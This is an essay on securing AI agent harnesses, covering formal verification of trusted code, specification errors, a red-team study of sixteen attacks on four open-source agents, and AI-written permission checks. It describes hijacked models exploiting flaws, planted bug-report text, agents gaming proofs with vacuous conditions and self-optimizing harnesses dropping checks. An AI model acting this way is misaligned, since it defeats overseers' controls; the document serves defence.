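Until recently, cost kept proofs out of nearly all software. The standard example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel whose C code has been proved to meet its specification for every input. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that verifying its 8,700 lines of C took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. That is 23 lines of proof for each line of code, and about 435 lines of code per person-year. At the same rate, Codex's 1.12 million lines would take about 2,600 person-years. The real figure would probably be higher, because interactions between parts make large programs harder to prove correct.

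Language models are well suited to this work because nobody has to trust them to do it. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, pointed out that a model's mistakes do no harm here, since the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) describes a harness that submits each proof to Coq, returns the failing step and the remaining goal to the agent, and repeats until Coq accepts the proof or the attempts run out. Like the policy code in an agent, Coq's kernel checks every result without relying on the model.

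Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reports that Anthropic, working with the company Theorem, used Claude to prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs test programs on huge numbers of generated inputs to look for crashes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that 239 of these test programs exit normally on every input under 64 MB, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion. The proofs assume a model of a RISC-V processor and of Linux.

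This is a large advance over testing, which can only sample the inputs. But the property is narrow, since a library that returns a wrong answer without crashing satisfies it. If Claude proved the same property of a harness's tool-call parser, an attacker could no longer exploit a memory error there, but the parser could still extract the wrong file path.

Other projects have proved more demanding properties. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind's agents proved properties of the reference implementation of Signal's encrypted messaging protocol. These include authentication and forward secrecy, which keeps old messages safe if an attacker later steals a key. The proofs apply to the unmodified machine code.

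| Program | Scope | Lines of proof |
|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 8,700 lines of C, full specification | 200,000 |
| OSS-Fuzz libraries | 239 test programs, no crashes | 180 million |
| Signal library | Main security properties of the protocol | 6.5 million |
| CPython | 4,071 functions | 613,318, including the copied functions |

The figure of 180 million lines for the OSS-Fuzz libraries comes from *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026). *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) puts it at a billion. Nobody will read that many lines of proof, or need to if the kernel that checks them is sound.

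Proofs about machine code also remove the compiler from the trusted computing base. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, gives this as a main reason for verifying compiled programs instead of source code, and adds that the same method works for any programming language. The developer must trust a description of the processor instead. L3M's theorems are about its Lean source, so they still depend on Lean's compiler.

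Several of these programs are much harder to verify than a mail broker would be, though none is an agent harness. A team that has reduced its trusted code to a few thousand lines can now reasonably consider proving it correct. A million-line harness that changes by thousands of lines a day is a worse candidate because, even if the proofs took little effort, somebody would have to keep specifying what all the new code should do.

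### Who checks the specification

When proofs are easy to produce, people still have to decide what to prove. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) discusses how Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had Claude translate the Claude Agent SDK into Lean, and sometimes into the modeling language TLA+. This led to 16 sets of fixes for bugs and race conditions, which are errors that depend on the timing of events. Tolmach and Klaus, whose company sells verification services, accept that the bugs were real. They object to treating such a run as evidence that the code is now correct, because the model wrote its own interpretation of the program and then proved things about that interpretation.

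Such interpretations are often wrong. When a research team asked Claude for a specification of etcd, a widely used database, Claude wrote essentially the textbook version of the underlying algorithm. The specification passed every formal check but bore little resemblance to etcd's code. Specifications from leading models scored nearly 100% for syntax but only about 46% for matching the program. Mechanical translation or differential testing would catch many of these errors.

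A specification can also match the code but fail to express the intended meaning. In another of Tolmach and Klaus's examples, a tool had to express the deliberately false step "if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51". The correct value is 45, since 3ˣ⁺² = 9 × 3ˣ. The tool declared *x* to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5. Anything follows from an impossible premise, so the false step became provable.

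The same error in the mail broker would be easy to overlook. A theorem might state that the broker writes only to known addresses, *provided that every requested address is known*. The kernel would accept the proof, but the theorem would not cover an attack that requests an unknown address. An AI agent rewarded for completing proofs has a reason to add such a condition.

Formal statements fail to match their intended meaning often enough to matter. Tolmach and Klaus cite an agent that got 89.5% of graduate-level mathematical statements to compile in Lean, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. In a study of program specifications, language models acting as judges missed a quarter of the failures, so a second model is not a sufficient check. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that about 38 of 290 machine-checked files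 that OpenAI released with its mathematics papers did not state the theorem their paper claimed. Unlike a mathematical theorem, the rules for an office's mail agent usually have no agreed wording to compare a formal statement against.

A proof's assumptions need the same scrutiny as its main claim, because a reader can't learn them from the words "formally verified" alone. In Lean, a developer can declare an axiom, which the kernel accepts without proof. The Ethereum Foundation reviewed a set of Lean proofs about SP1, a virtual machine for RISC-V programs, by listing what the code assumed and what it proved, and comparing both with the public announcement. The announcement included some unusual assumptions, such as that memory behaves consistently.

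Writing the proof sometimes exposes errors in the specification. L3M's developers proved that a child of the root agent can hold a grant that exceeds the root's, because each child also receives access to its parent's own Git branches, which the parent's stored grant doesn't list. They would have liked to show that no descendant's grant exceeds the root's, but instead proved a weaker version that allows for those branches. The work on *PerMIT* also led to corrections of its specification. Lean could expose these mistakes because the claims were false, but it doesn't check whether a true claim is strong enough.

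Somebody has to read the statements and definitions that the proofs rely on, which can be long. Signal's proofs rest on about 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and processor description, about 1/250 the length of the proofs but three times the length of seL4's C code. A human guided the agent that wrote the specifications, and the proof assistant's kernel checked the proofs against the approved specifications.

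There may be no one person who can judge whether a specification captures an agent's rules correctly. The office manager knows which client may see which contract but can't read Lean, and the engineer who reads Lean doesn't know the clients. To combine their knowledge, the engineer can run the specification on a dozen sample messages and ask the manager which ones should go out. The engineer should also confirm that at least one realistic message meets the theorem's conditions, and that the proof fails for a deliberately broken broker. These last two checks would expose the impossible premise and the condition that every address is already known.

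## What a smaller trusted part costs in useful work

A team can realistically prove its trusted code correct only if there isn't much of it. Whether the agent becomes less useful depends on whether the team writes a harness with few lines, gives the model little authority, or puts strong isolation around whatever the model runs. A harness can have any of these properties without the others, though people often treat them as one.

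Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a failing test. A short harness is easier to review but may not be able to resume after a crash. A model with little authority may be allowed to edit the code but not run the test, so it can't check its own fix. An agent on an isolated machine can run anything there, but someone has to copy the project in, copy the result out and decide which credentials to leave out.

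### A hundred lines and a general shell

The smallest harness in this comparison, mini-SWE-agent, gives its model more authority than many large harnesses do, because its only tool is a general shell. The harness never summarizes the conversation history. Barbaste and colleagues list only limits on cost and on the number of steps as its safety controls.

The loop needs only about 100 lines because the shell provides what other harnesses build as tools. The model searches the project and edits files with the operating system's search and text programs. The harness therefore has no typed arguments to check, so only the container can enforce a rule about a particular file.

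Barbaste and colleagues report that mini-SWE-agent scores in the same range as harnesses a thousand times larger on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents must resolve real GitHub issues. They warn that the developers reported their own figures, using different models on different dates, so a newer model could be making up for a weaker harness. The comparison still suggests that a good model with a shell can fix many bugs without an elaborate harness.

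The harness can still make a difference. Dai cites *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), which found that changing the harness alone could move scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 15 percentage points. Barbaste and colleagues describe Agentic Harness Engineering, a system by Lin and colleagues that improves harnesses automatically. It started from a shell-only harness much like mini-SWE-agent and reached 71.9% on the same benchmark. When Lin and colleagues tested the additions separately, the gains came from tools, long-term memory and the code around tool calls, while the system prompt alone did not help.

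Some tasks need far less access than a shell provides. Agentless, an earlier program, has the model locate a fault, propose a repair and validate it in a fixed order. Its developers reported results competitive with agent loops on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of the benchmark. Because the model never chooses the next action, a hijacked model can do little. However, the program can only repair bugs.

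### Pi's small core

Pi starts with four tools and a base prompt of about 300 tokens. Its developers leave everything else to extensions that the user can see. The user also has to supply a container for isolation. Without one, Pi's readable loop runs commands with the user's full permissions.

Dai found that the loop contains no error-handling blocks. The code that connects to a model provider must turn every failure into an ordinary final message marked as an error, so the loop handles only one kind of result. The loop treats damaged tool calls strictly and with very little code. If a reply reaches its length limit, the loop rejects every tool call in it, because any of them might be incomplete.

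But the code around the loop has grown and now includes much that Pi's developers once rejected. They have added two ways to summarize long conversations and reserved a place for sub-agents in saved sessions. They also maintain a program that generates a catalog of models' quirks, and at 2,998 lines it is longer than the package containing the agent loop.

Deep Agents, the harness from LangChain's makers, has moved the other way. Its developers removed the built-in prompt and took the planning tool out of the default setup. Dai concludes that harnesses are providing less guidance to the model and more support for recovering from interruptions. This makes sense, since a better model needs fewer instructions but a long task still has to survive a lost connection.

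### L3M with and without a shell

Tests of Amazon's L3M, the harness written in Lean, measure more directly how much authority adds to useful work. Its developers ran it on Terminal-Bench 4.0.0, which gives an agent a container and an instruction, then runs the task's tests on the result. They chose 37 tasks that worked in their environment and that a public Claude Code run had finished in a median time of at most an hour. Every configuration used Claude Opus 5 with the same reasoning effort and output limit, a 75-minute deadline and three attempts per task.

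Pass@3 is the share of tasks that an agent solves in at least one of three attempts. The last three columns are averages over successful attempts.

| Configuration | Pass@3 | Tasks solved | Model calls | Tokens (millions) | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, permission checks bypassed | 59.5% | 22 | 53.0 | 4.43 | 24.6 |
| L3M with a shell, no review | 41.7% | 15 | 53.2 | 7.70 | 25.4 |
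| L3M with a shell, review, disputes approved | 40.5% | 15 | 100.9 | 12.10 | 30.4 |
| L3M with a shell, review, disputes refused | 43.2% | 16 | 107.3 | 12.81 | 28.1 |
| L3M without a shell | 27.0% | 10 | 53.3 | 7.74 | 21.6 |
| L3M without a shell or agent-written programs | 24.3% | 9 | 41.5 | 6.17 | 24.5 |

The task counts follow from the percentages. A rate of 41.7% matches 15 tasks out of 36 but no whole number out of 37, so that row is apparently missing one task.

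The 18-point gap between Claude Code and L3M with a shell is a poor measure of how much restricting authority reduces useful work. Claude Code is a mature product, whereas L3M's developers had not tuned its prompt, tool descriptions or context handling. L3M used 74% more tokens than Claude Code for about the same number of model calls. Removing L3M's shell hardly changed that, which suggests that the inefficiency comes from the harness and not from the restrictions. The task selection also favored Claude Code because it excluded tasks that Claude Code had been slow to finish. Authority may still explain part of the gap, since Claude Code's shell could reach the network, while L3M's standard shell tool runs in a sandbox without network access.

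Removing the shell from L3M is a cleaner test because the harness and model stay the same. The remaining tools either make changes that L3M can undo, such as editing a file, or act within limits a person set in advance, such as fetching pages from named websites. Solved tasks fell from 15 to 10, which *L3M* describes as keeping about two thirds of what the shell delivers. Successful attempts fell proportionally more, from 34 to 18, so the agent also became less reliable at the tasks it could still solve.

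With so few tasks, the amount of useful work lost by removing the shell is uncertain. Standard 95% intervals are about 27% to 58% with the shell and about 15% to 43% without it. A task-by-task comparison would be more precise, since both versions attempted the same tasks.

The developers also tested programs that the agent writes and then uses as tools. Such a program can do only what the agent already had permission to do. For example, it could read every file in a folder and list the unfinished items, so that the model has to process only the list. Five of the 18 successful attempts without a shell used these programs, but the agent solved only one fewer task with them turned off. Successful attempts took more model calls on average when the programs were available, although the two versions didn't solve the same set of tasks. L3M's prompt did not encourage the model to write programs,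 so a prompt that did might increase the benefit.

L3M's trusted code is nearly the same in all of these versions, so the experiment measures how much useful work the agent loses when it has less authority, not the effect of having less trusted code. An agent could lose a similar amount if a developer removed the shell from a million-line harness. More typed tools might recover some of that work. In the opening example, a tool that runs only the project's tests, inside a sandbox, would let the agent check its fix without a general shell.

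### What review costs

L3M can also keep the shell and have a second model review each command. The reviewer judges whether the command is safe, based on the command itself and the agent's reason for it. The agent can run a command judged safe, withdraw the command, or switch to a tool that needs no review. If the agent insists on a command the reviewer considers risky, the reviewer reads its defense and decides again. A person settles any remaining dispute. The benchmark used a fixed setting instead of a person, approving every disputed command in one configuration and rejecting every one in the other.

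Shell commands made up a quarter of all tool calls. About 90% of them ended with a safe verdict. The agent switched to another tool after 6% and withdrew 2%. Another 2.4% ended in a dispute, or about 6 in every 1,000 tool calls. Disputes at that rate would interrupt a user far less often than an approval prompt for every command.

Review hardly changed the number of solved tasks, but mainly added computation. Each reviewed command added about 2.6 model calls and a median of 8.6 seconds. Across a whole attempt, review added about 85% more calls and 50% more tokens, although the reviewer, Claude Sonnet 4.6, is cheaper than the agent's own model.

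These figures do not show how much protection review provides, because ordinary benchmark tasks don't test it against an attacker. The reviewer judged about two thirds of the commands safe in the first round. When it did not, about nine in ten second rounds ended with a verdict of safe. Those reversals may be right when an honest agent explains a legitimate command, but a hijacked model can also write a defense of its command. L3M's developers therefore treat review as an extra layer and rely on the capability tokens as the boundary.

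### How NanoClaw grew

NanoClaw attracted users because its code was small enough to read, but its history shows how hard it is to keep code that small. Its starting size is unclear. When NanoClaw appeared on 31 January 2026, VentureBeat described about 500 lines of TypeScript, but that covered only the core logic. The makers' launch text on Product Hunt's *NanoClaw* page gave 4,000 lines.

Counts by outsiders in March were higher. *Can You Trust Code You Can't Read?* (2026) reported about 7,500 lines on 5 March. *NanoClaw Architecture Analysis / Real-World Scenario Q&A* (2026), an article written mostly by Claude Code, found about 7,300 lines and five runtime dependencies in version 1.2.12 on 13 March. Neither explains which files it counted.

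The project's release history, NanoClaw (2026), also records the program's size as about 40,000 tokens on 24 March and 43,800 on 15 April. At roughly ten tokens per line, the March figure would be about 4,000 lines, so the higher outside counts may include tests or other supporting files. The developers released a complete rewrite on 22 April. Most of the growth must have come with the rewrite or after it, because the program's size had barely changed up to a week before.

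NanoCo now counts about 29,300 lines in 200 runtime files. The page giving this count is undated, but at least part of it is recent, because it lists the chat service Mattermost, which NanoClaw added on 23 September. The program has grown roughly four- to sevenfold since March, depending on the starting figure. It is nearly 60 times the size of the original 500 lines, but those covered only the core. Direct dependencies fell from five to three in late March, partly because the developers wrote their own logging code, and have since risen to 12.

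Much of the added code serves people who use the assistant every day. Releases have added user accounts and roles, support for several connections to the same chat service, an administrative command line, scheduled tasks, and updates that can recover from an interruption. A restart no longer stops a running agent or loses an open approval request.

Other additions are for security. NanoClaw can hold messages from unknown senders and messages between agents for approval. It limits the number of processes in each container, removes Linux privileges that the agent doesn't need, and can force all of an agent's network traffic through the gateway that holds the credentials.

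This code can have security flaws of its own. On 4 July the developers fixed an error in which a command that a person had approved ran with the host's full authority instead of the requesting agent's. The fix stores the requester's identity with the approval and runs the command under that identity. The same day, they fixed a second error. The packaged service never loaded the file containing the settings for the network restriction and the memory and processor limits, so users could not turn them on in the supported way.

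NanoCo still says that NanoClaw takes an afternoon to understand. VentureBeat estimated eight minutes for the original core, and at that pace 29,300 lines would take nearly eight hours. NanoClaw is still about one fifteenth the size of OpenClaw by NanoCo's count, and a security team could reasonably read all of it. But the team would also have to consider Docker and the credential store, and keep up with releases that change how containers start or how approvals work.

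### Sixteen attacks on four agents

Pirch and colleagues tested whether different approaches to building an agent lead to better isolation. They chose the most popular open-source project of each of four kinds:

- OpenClaw, which aims for broad functionality
- IronClaw, which puts security first, with a core in Rust and tools that run in WebAssembly sandboxes
- Nanobot, a minimal agent whose core loop has fewer than 6,000 lines of Python
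- NemoClaw, NVIDIA's wrapper, which runs OpenClaw inside a restricted container

Each agent ran in its own virtual machine, which the researchers restored to a clean state before every test. A monitor in the operating system's kernel recorded what happened, so the results didn't depend on what the agent reported. The attacker could send the agent messages or supply a skill, but had no direct access to the computer. An attack counted as successful if it reached its goal in any of three tries. The table shows how many attacks succeeded with the open-weight model Qwen3.5-122B.

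| What the attacks targeted | Tests | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control over which commands and programs run | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Separation between users, skills and memory | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| The agent's code and settings, and secrets on the host | 5 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Outgoing messages and web requests | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Logs and security audits | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
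| Total | 16 | 16 | 7 | 7 | 11 |

Nanobot did well in the third row because of its sandbox. The sandbox is off by default because it works only on Linux, but the researchers turned it on, as the project's documentation recommends. With it on, all five attacks on the host failed. All five succeeded against OpenClaw, which doesn't use a sandbox by default. A short loop makes it easier to find out that the sandbox is off, but the loop itself would not stop a shell command from reading a password file.

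Nanobot's small size did not protect it where it had no boundaries between components. One skill could read another's private files, and a skill could overwrite the agent's memory. Nanobot's core is short because most functions are tools outside it, but those tools still share one conversation with the core.

IronClaw's seven successes are harder to interpret because four of the tests didn't apply to it. The researchers attribute this partly to IronClaw having fewer features. Leaving out a feature is a reliable defense, but users then have to do without it.

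NemoClaw, which runs the whole agent inside a container, stopped four of the five attacks on the host without any change to OpenClaw's code. But OpenClaw still mixed its users' data inside the container, and all five attacks on the separation between users succeeded. The container limits what the agent may reach on the computer, but has no information about which user may see which secret.

None of the four agents stopped one user from obtaining another's data or blocked messages to people the agent had no reason to contact. NanoClaw's design addresses the first problem by giving separate groups of agents separate workspaces and containers. Pirch and colleagues did not test this separation, so it's unclear how well it works.

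The totals are not a ranking of risk, because the tests differ in severity and leave out more complicated attacks. They also depend on the model. With GPT-5.5, five attacks succeeded against OpenClaw and six against IronClaw, but this does not make OpenClaw safer. GPT-5.5, the more capable model, refused some requests, and because of the cost, the researchers did not develop new attacks on OpenClaw to get around the refusals. For a designer who assumes a hijacked model, the results with the more compliant model better show what the harness itself enforces.

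### The case for larger harnesses

Barbaste and colleagues argue that larger harnesses differ from mini-SWE-agent mainly in safety, recovery, cost control and extensions, not in whether they can complete a task. These features do little to raise benchmark scores. If an attempt crashes after 20 minutes, a benchmark can count it as a failure and start the next one, but a user whose agent has been working overnight would want it to continue where it stopped. If a harness never summarizes its history, the conversation will also eventually become too long for the model to read.

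Usability also affects security, because people will turn off restrictions that make an agent inconvenient to run. A clear approval screen, a sandbox that works on every operating system and an updater that doesn't break the installation all require code, but they make users safer.

But most of this code doesn't have to be trusted. The table shows which useful features could still break the small office's rule about known addresses if a broker enforces it.

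| Feature | What a fault could do | Trusted for the mail rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Resuming a conversation after a crash | Lose or repeat work | No |
| Summarizing a long conversation | Make the model forget its task | No |
| Adapting to a model's peculiarities | Produce the wrong request | No |
| Showing a message for approval | Display the wrong recipient | Only if the rule requires approval |
| Restoring open approvals after a restart | Apply a yes to another message | Only if the rule requires approval |
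| Updating the broker | Replace the recipient check | Yes |

A bug Dai found in Pi shows the difference. Pi uses the wording of a provider's error message to decide whether a conversation has become too long, so it could mistake a temporary limit on requests for an overlong conversation. One version then permanently replaced the history with a summary. Dai recommends giving errors explicit types and leaving the history alone when the cause is unclear. Losing the history seriously harms the user, but it would not let a hijacked model send mail to a stranger if a broker enforced the rule against it.

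This argument applies only once the developer has separated the trusted code from the rest, which takes work. Even then, a fault in the untrusted part can ruin the agent's work.

Recovery code can also become trusted because the policy relies on it. L3M saves a file's old contents before each edit, so it can let the model edit files without review. A rule that the agent must never permanently destroy a file then depends on the undo code and on Git's storage. If the user trusts both, the agent can rewrite a whole project without asking permission for every change.

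## When the model writes or changes the trusted code

A harness can keep the model out of its trusted computing base at run time and still rely on checks that a model wrote. Suppose the developer of the small office's mail broker has a coding agent write the recipient check, and the check ignores everything after the @ sign. The broker then accepts a stranger's address whenever the part before the @ sign matches an entry in the address book. A hijacked model could exploit this flaw months later.

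The flaw may be accidental, or an attacker may have caused it by planting text in a bug report that the coding agent read. Either way, the office's mail rule depends on the coding agent's model until somebody verifies the check by other means. A model can enter the trusted part in several ways.

| Route | What the model changes | Who is affected | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers ship AI-written code | The harness, including its checks | Every user who updates | The developers' tests and review |
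| The agent edits its own settings or memory | Permission rules, hooks, notes | One user or team | Files the agent cannot write |
| The agent writes new tools or skills | Programs and instructions | One user or team | Limits on what the new code can reach |
| A user has a coding agent customize the harness | That user's copy of the source code | One user | The user's own review |

Editing a permission rule matters much more than editing notes or skills, because it changes what the harness enforces. Codex agents keep a memory across sessions, and Hermes has a loop in which the agent improves its own skills, according to Barbaste and colleagues. Notes and skill text only influence the model, and a harness designed on the assumption that the model is hijacked already allows for that.

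### How much of a harness AI writes

The most direct figures are for Claude Code. In December 2025 its creator, Boris Cherny, posted that he had landed 259 pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase) in thirty days, and that Claude Code had written every line (quoted in Willison, 2025). By June, he was describing the product as "100% written by Claude Code" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The head of Claude Code hasn’t ‘written a line of code’*). *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026), the team's own account from October, gives about 90%. The lower figure is probably safer because it comes from a written engineering account rather than a remark on stage.

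Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged across the company as of May 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company’s code* (2026) reports a similar figure from OpenAI's president. His figure covers all of OpenAI's code, so the share for Codex could be higher or lower.

If a model wrote 90% of Claude Code, it very likely wrote at least part of the permission checks. The quality of those checks depends on how well people specified, tested and reviewed them, which the percentage doesn't measure.

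### Thompson's compiler

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described the underlying problem in his 1984 lecture "Reflections on Trusting Trust". A compiler translates source code into a program the machine can run, and is itself a program. Thompson's attack used the usual practice of building each version of a compiler with the previous one.

1. Change the compiler's source so that it adds a secret password whenever it compiles the login program.
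2. Add a second change, so that the compiler inserts both changes whenever it compiles a compiler.
3. Build this version and install it.
4. Restore the original source code.

Anyone who then builds the compiler from its clean source gets another compromised compiler and cannot detect the compromise by reading the source. Thompson concluded that people cannot trust code they did not entirely create themselves.

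Claude Code has a similar loop, because a Claude model running in one version writes most of the code for the next. Nobody can read the model's weights the way an engineer reads source code. If training had given the model a tendency to weaken permission checks, the model could weaken them in each new release.

But the analogy fails on an important point, because Thompson's flaw was absent from the source, whereas a coding model's output is source code, which people can read, test and sometimes prove correct. If a developer removes a flaw from that code, the next build won't contain it unless a model writes it again. The LiteLLM compromise was closer to Thompson's case, since the malicious code was in the published packages but not in the repository.

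This protection works only if someone checks the code. The Claude Code team says that nobody keeps a complete mental model of the codebase (InfoQ, *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code*, 2026). Claude models also do much of the checking. In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, paddo (2026) points out that every AI reviewer in the team's process is Claude, so the reviewers may miss the kinds of mistakes Claude tends to make.

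The computer scientist David A. Wheeler developed a defense against Thompson's attack on compilers. A developer builds the suspect compiler's source with an unrelated compiler, uses the result to build the same source again, and checks that the output is identical to the suspect program. The nearest equivalent for code review is to use a model from another company. In paddo's logs, a second model reviewed 51 changes that Claude had passed and found a serious bug in 29 of them. The changes came from one developer, and another review by Claude might have found some of the same bugs. The result still supports using a second model, although reviews can't be compared exactly the way compiled programs can.

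### Whether review keeps pace

Anthropic's main repository, which doesn't include Claude Code, went from 2,500 changes a day in May 2026 to more than 30,000 in September. Reviewing 30,000 changes at just five minutes each would take 2,500 hours, a full day's work for more than 300 people. Codex's developers are also producing more. Epoch AI had language models estimate how long each merged change would have taken an engineer without AI. For the 41 core contributors, the share of working days with output estimated at 24 hours or more rose from 2% in the second quarter of 2025 to 8% a year later. These estimates are rough, but all the extra output needs review.

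The Claude Code team has therefore given most of the reading to machines. Wang describes the path of a typical change.

1. Claude runs the tests, and a second agent reviews the change in a fresh context.
2. After the author opens a pull request, several agents look for bugs, and others vote on each finding.
3. A separate review looks for security problems. Open findings from either review block the change.
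4. A classifier decides whether the change needs approval from no one, one person or two. Some parts of the code always need a person.
5. Anthropic's employees use the new version before the public does, and the team can quickly turn off or undo a faulty change.

According to *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (Osmani, 2026), an agent commonly handles the follow-up too, such as fixing an issue that a reviewer found. Claude can therefore write a change, review it and repair it. In June, Cherny said that a human still approved the changes Claude reviewed. By October, the lowest-risk changes no longer needed human approval.

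From June to September, merged changes more than doubled, while the share that developers had to revert fell by more than 40%. This is good evidence that quality held up, although an exact doubling and an exact 40% fall would still mean 20% more reverted changes (2 × 0.6 = 1.2). Reverts are also a weak measure of security, because developers revert a change when they notice that something has broken, and a missing permission check breaks nothing until someone exploits it.

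Evidence on AI reviewers is mixed. Cherny said that a team of Claude reviewers caught "pretty much every bug". Anthropic tested its automated reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. Engineers had missed those bugs, so catching a third is useful, but the other two thirds would still have reached users. Thorough AI review is also expensive. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* gives a typical price of $15 to $25 per review. At that price, reviewing 30,000 changes a day would cost at least $450,000 a day.

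Human reviewers seem to be under strain. *A practical guide to risk-based code review* (Buenahora, 2026) cites a study in which reviewers saw a growing number of AI-written changes. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, they left 22% fewer comments on the code, and changes waited more than three times as long. Better code could explain the higher approval rate, but the longer waits suggest that reviewers were overloaded.

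Sorting changes by risk may help. Zartis, relaying Meta's figures, reports that changes Meta's system merged automatically were reverted at a third of the rate of the others. But the system selects low-risk changes for automatic merging, so this doesn't show that machines review as well as people. A classifier that chooses the level of review also becomes part of the trusted computing base, since it could let a change to the policy code through without human review. A fixed list of files that always require human review is more dependable. It works best when the trusted code is small and runs separately, because otherwise a change to an unlisted file could still interfere with the checks.

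### Files the agent cannot write

An agent's settings need stronger protection than its notes. *L3M*, the harness written in Lean, keeps each agent's grant on a Git branch that the agent never writes to. A person can change the grant by editing a file and committing it, but the agent's file tools can't read or write the folder that contains that file.

L3M applies a milder rule to an agent's standing instructions. Each agent may freely edit its own copy, but only a person can publish those edits to the shared version that other agents copy. This prevents a hijacked agent from spreading bad instructions by this route.

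### Approval of exact bytes

The agent has to be able to edit some files that contain commands, such as the Makefile that tells a build tool what to run. L3M lets the agent edit the Makefile but ties permission to run it to a hash, a short value computed from the file's exact bytes. Changing even one character changes the hash, so the earlier permission no longer applies.

1. The agent edits the Makefile.
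2. A person reads it and approves it with a command that agents cannot run.
3. L3M stores a hash of the Makefile, the files it includes by name and the scripts it calls. No agent session can write to the place where L3M stores the hash.
4. Before each run, L3M checks that these files are unchanged. If the agent has edited any of them, the build won't run until a person approves it again.

The model can't supply arguments to an approved build either, so it can't use them to alter the commands. This ensures that the computer runs what a person read, provided the hash covers everything that affects what runs. The hash doesn't cover the project's ordinary source code, and compiling source code can run programs, so the build still needs a sandbox.

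Exact approval also takes a reviewer's attention, so it suits files that rarely change. If an agent edits its build files 20 times a day, the reviewer will either have to read them 20 times or start approving them unread.

L3M can also divide the work between two agents. One writes and compiles a program but isn't allowed to run it, and the other runs that exact program, identified by its hash, but can't change it. An attacker who hijacks the first agent can produce hostile code, but the code won't run unless it is handed over to the second agent.

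### Tools the agent writes for itself

Requiring approval for every new tool would be slow, so L3M limits what the tools can do instead. The tools are small Lean programs, which L3M calls sealed programs and offers to the agent the next time it starts. A sealed program's type, slightly simplified, includes these parts:

```
structure ToolProgram where
  footprint : List String
  run : ProgramCaps -> String -> Confined footprint String
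```

The `footprint` lists the kinds of operation the program may use, such as reading files or contacting the network. `ProgramCaps` holds capability tokens the agent already has, and `Confined footprint` makes the listed operations the only ones available. The program in the earlier example lists a project's unfinished items, so its footprint contains only file reading. If the program also tried to fetch a web page, Lean would reject it. A person can therefore see what kinds of access a program has without reading the rest of it.

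L3M makes three checks when it loads the program.

- *Form.* The file must be a single expression that uses only approved definitions. L3M checks the form before Lean fully processes the file, because processing Lean source can run code.
- *Type.* The program must fit the structure above and use only the operations it lists.
- *Permission.* Programs must be allowed to use those operations, and the agent's tokens must cover them.

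A program that only reads files then runs without review, while one that signs requests to Amazon's cloud service needs review.

Zhang's Agent libOS applies the same principle to TypeScript. Generated tools run under Deno, which executes JavaScript and TypeScript, and may not import other code. To reach a file or service, a tool sends a request to the runtime, which applies the permission checks it uses for built-in tools.

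| | L3M | Agent libOS |
|---|---|---|
| Language of generated tools | Lean | TypeScript |
| When it stops an unlisted or unauthorized operation | When it loads the program | When the program requests the operation |
| What keeps the code from going around the checks | Lean's type checker and the loading checks | Deno and limits on the process |
| What nobody has proved | That hostile source can't affect the computer while loading | That hostile code can't escape Deno |

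L3M gives people more information before the program runs, but it requires the agent to write Lean. Agent libOS can use a far more common language, but this adds a large general-purpose runtime to the trusted computing base. Its operator can also add Python modules to that base by loading them at start-up. A model-written function that is untrusted as a generated tool would therefore become trusted if the operator loaded it as a module.

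Under either design, a tool written by a hijacked agent may remain after the attack ends and misuse the agent's permissions or give it false results. A user who discovers an attack should therefore remove any tools the agent wrote during it. Restoring an old copy of an agent can also bring back permissions that someone has since withdrawn. Agent libOS prevents this by checking the restored permissions against the current ones.

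### Harnesses that improve themselves

Agentic Harness Engineering, the automatic system described earlier, rewrites a harness's tools and the code around tool calls to raise the harness's benchmark score. Most coding benchmarks don't test whether permission checks work, so the system could remove them without lowering the score.

Proofs help only if the system can't change what they prove. *L3M* points out that a change that breaks one of its theorems won't build unless the change also weakens the theorem. It recommends keeping the specification and the scoring rules under a separate permission that the optimizing agent doesn't have, and checking every candidate change for new assumptions.

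### A different copy for every user

Users customize NanoClaw by changing its source code. NanoCo tells them to make their own copy and "have your coding agent shape it to you". Support for channels and model providers comes as skills that add code only to the copies that need it. By NanoCo's count, NanoClaw has no configuration files to edit by hand, compared with 53 for OpenClaw.

A user who needs only Slack doesn't have the WhatsApp code, as with OpenClaw's separate packages. A setting that turned WhatsApp off would leave its code in place, and a later mistake could turn it on again.

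The disadvantage is that a review of NanoClaw doesn't fully cover anyone's customized copy. The 18 channels NanoCo lists allow 2¹⁸, or 262,144, combinations, though most probably behave alike because the channels are largely separate. Direct edits by a coding agent are a greater problem because they can change any part of the program, including the code that starts containers and delivers messages. NanoCo says users don't need to know how to code, so many of them can't review those edits.

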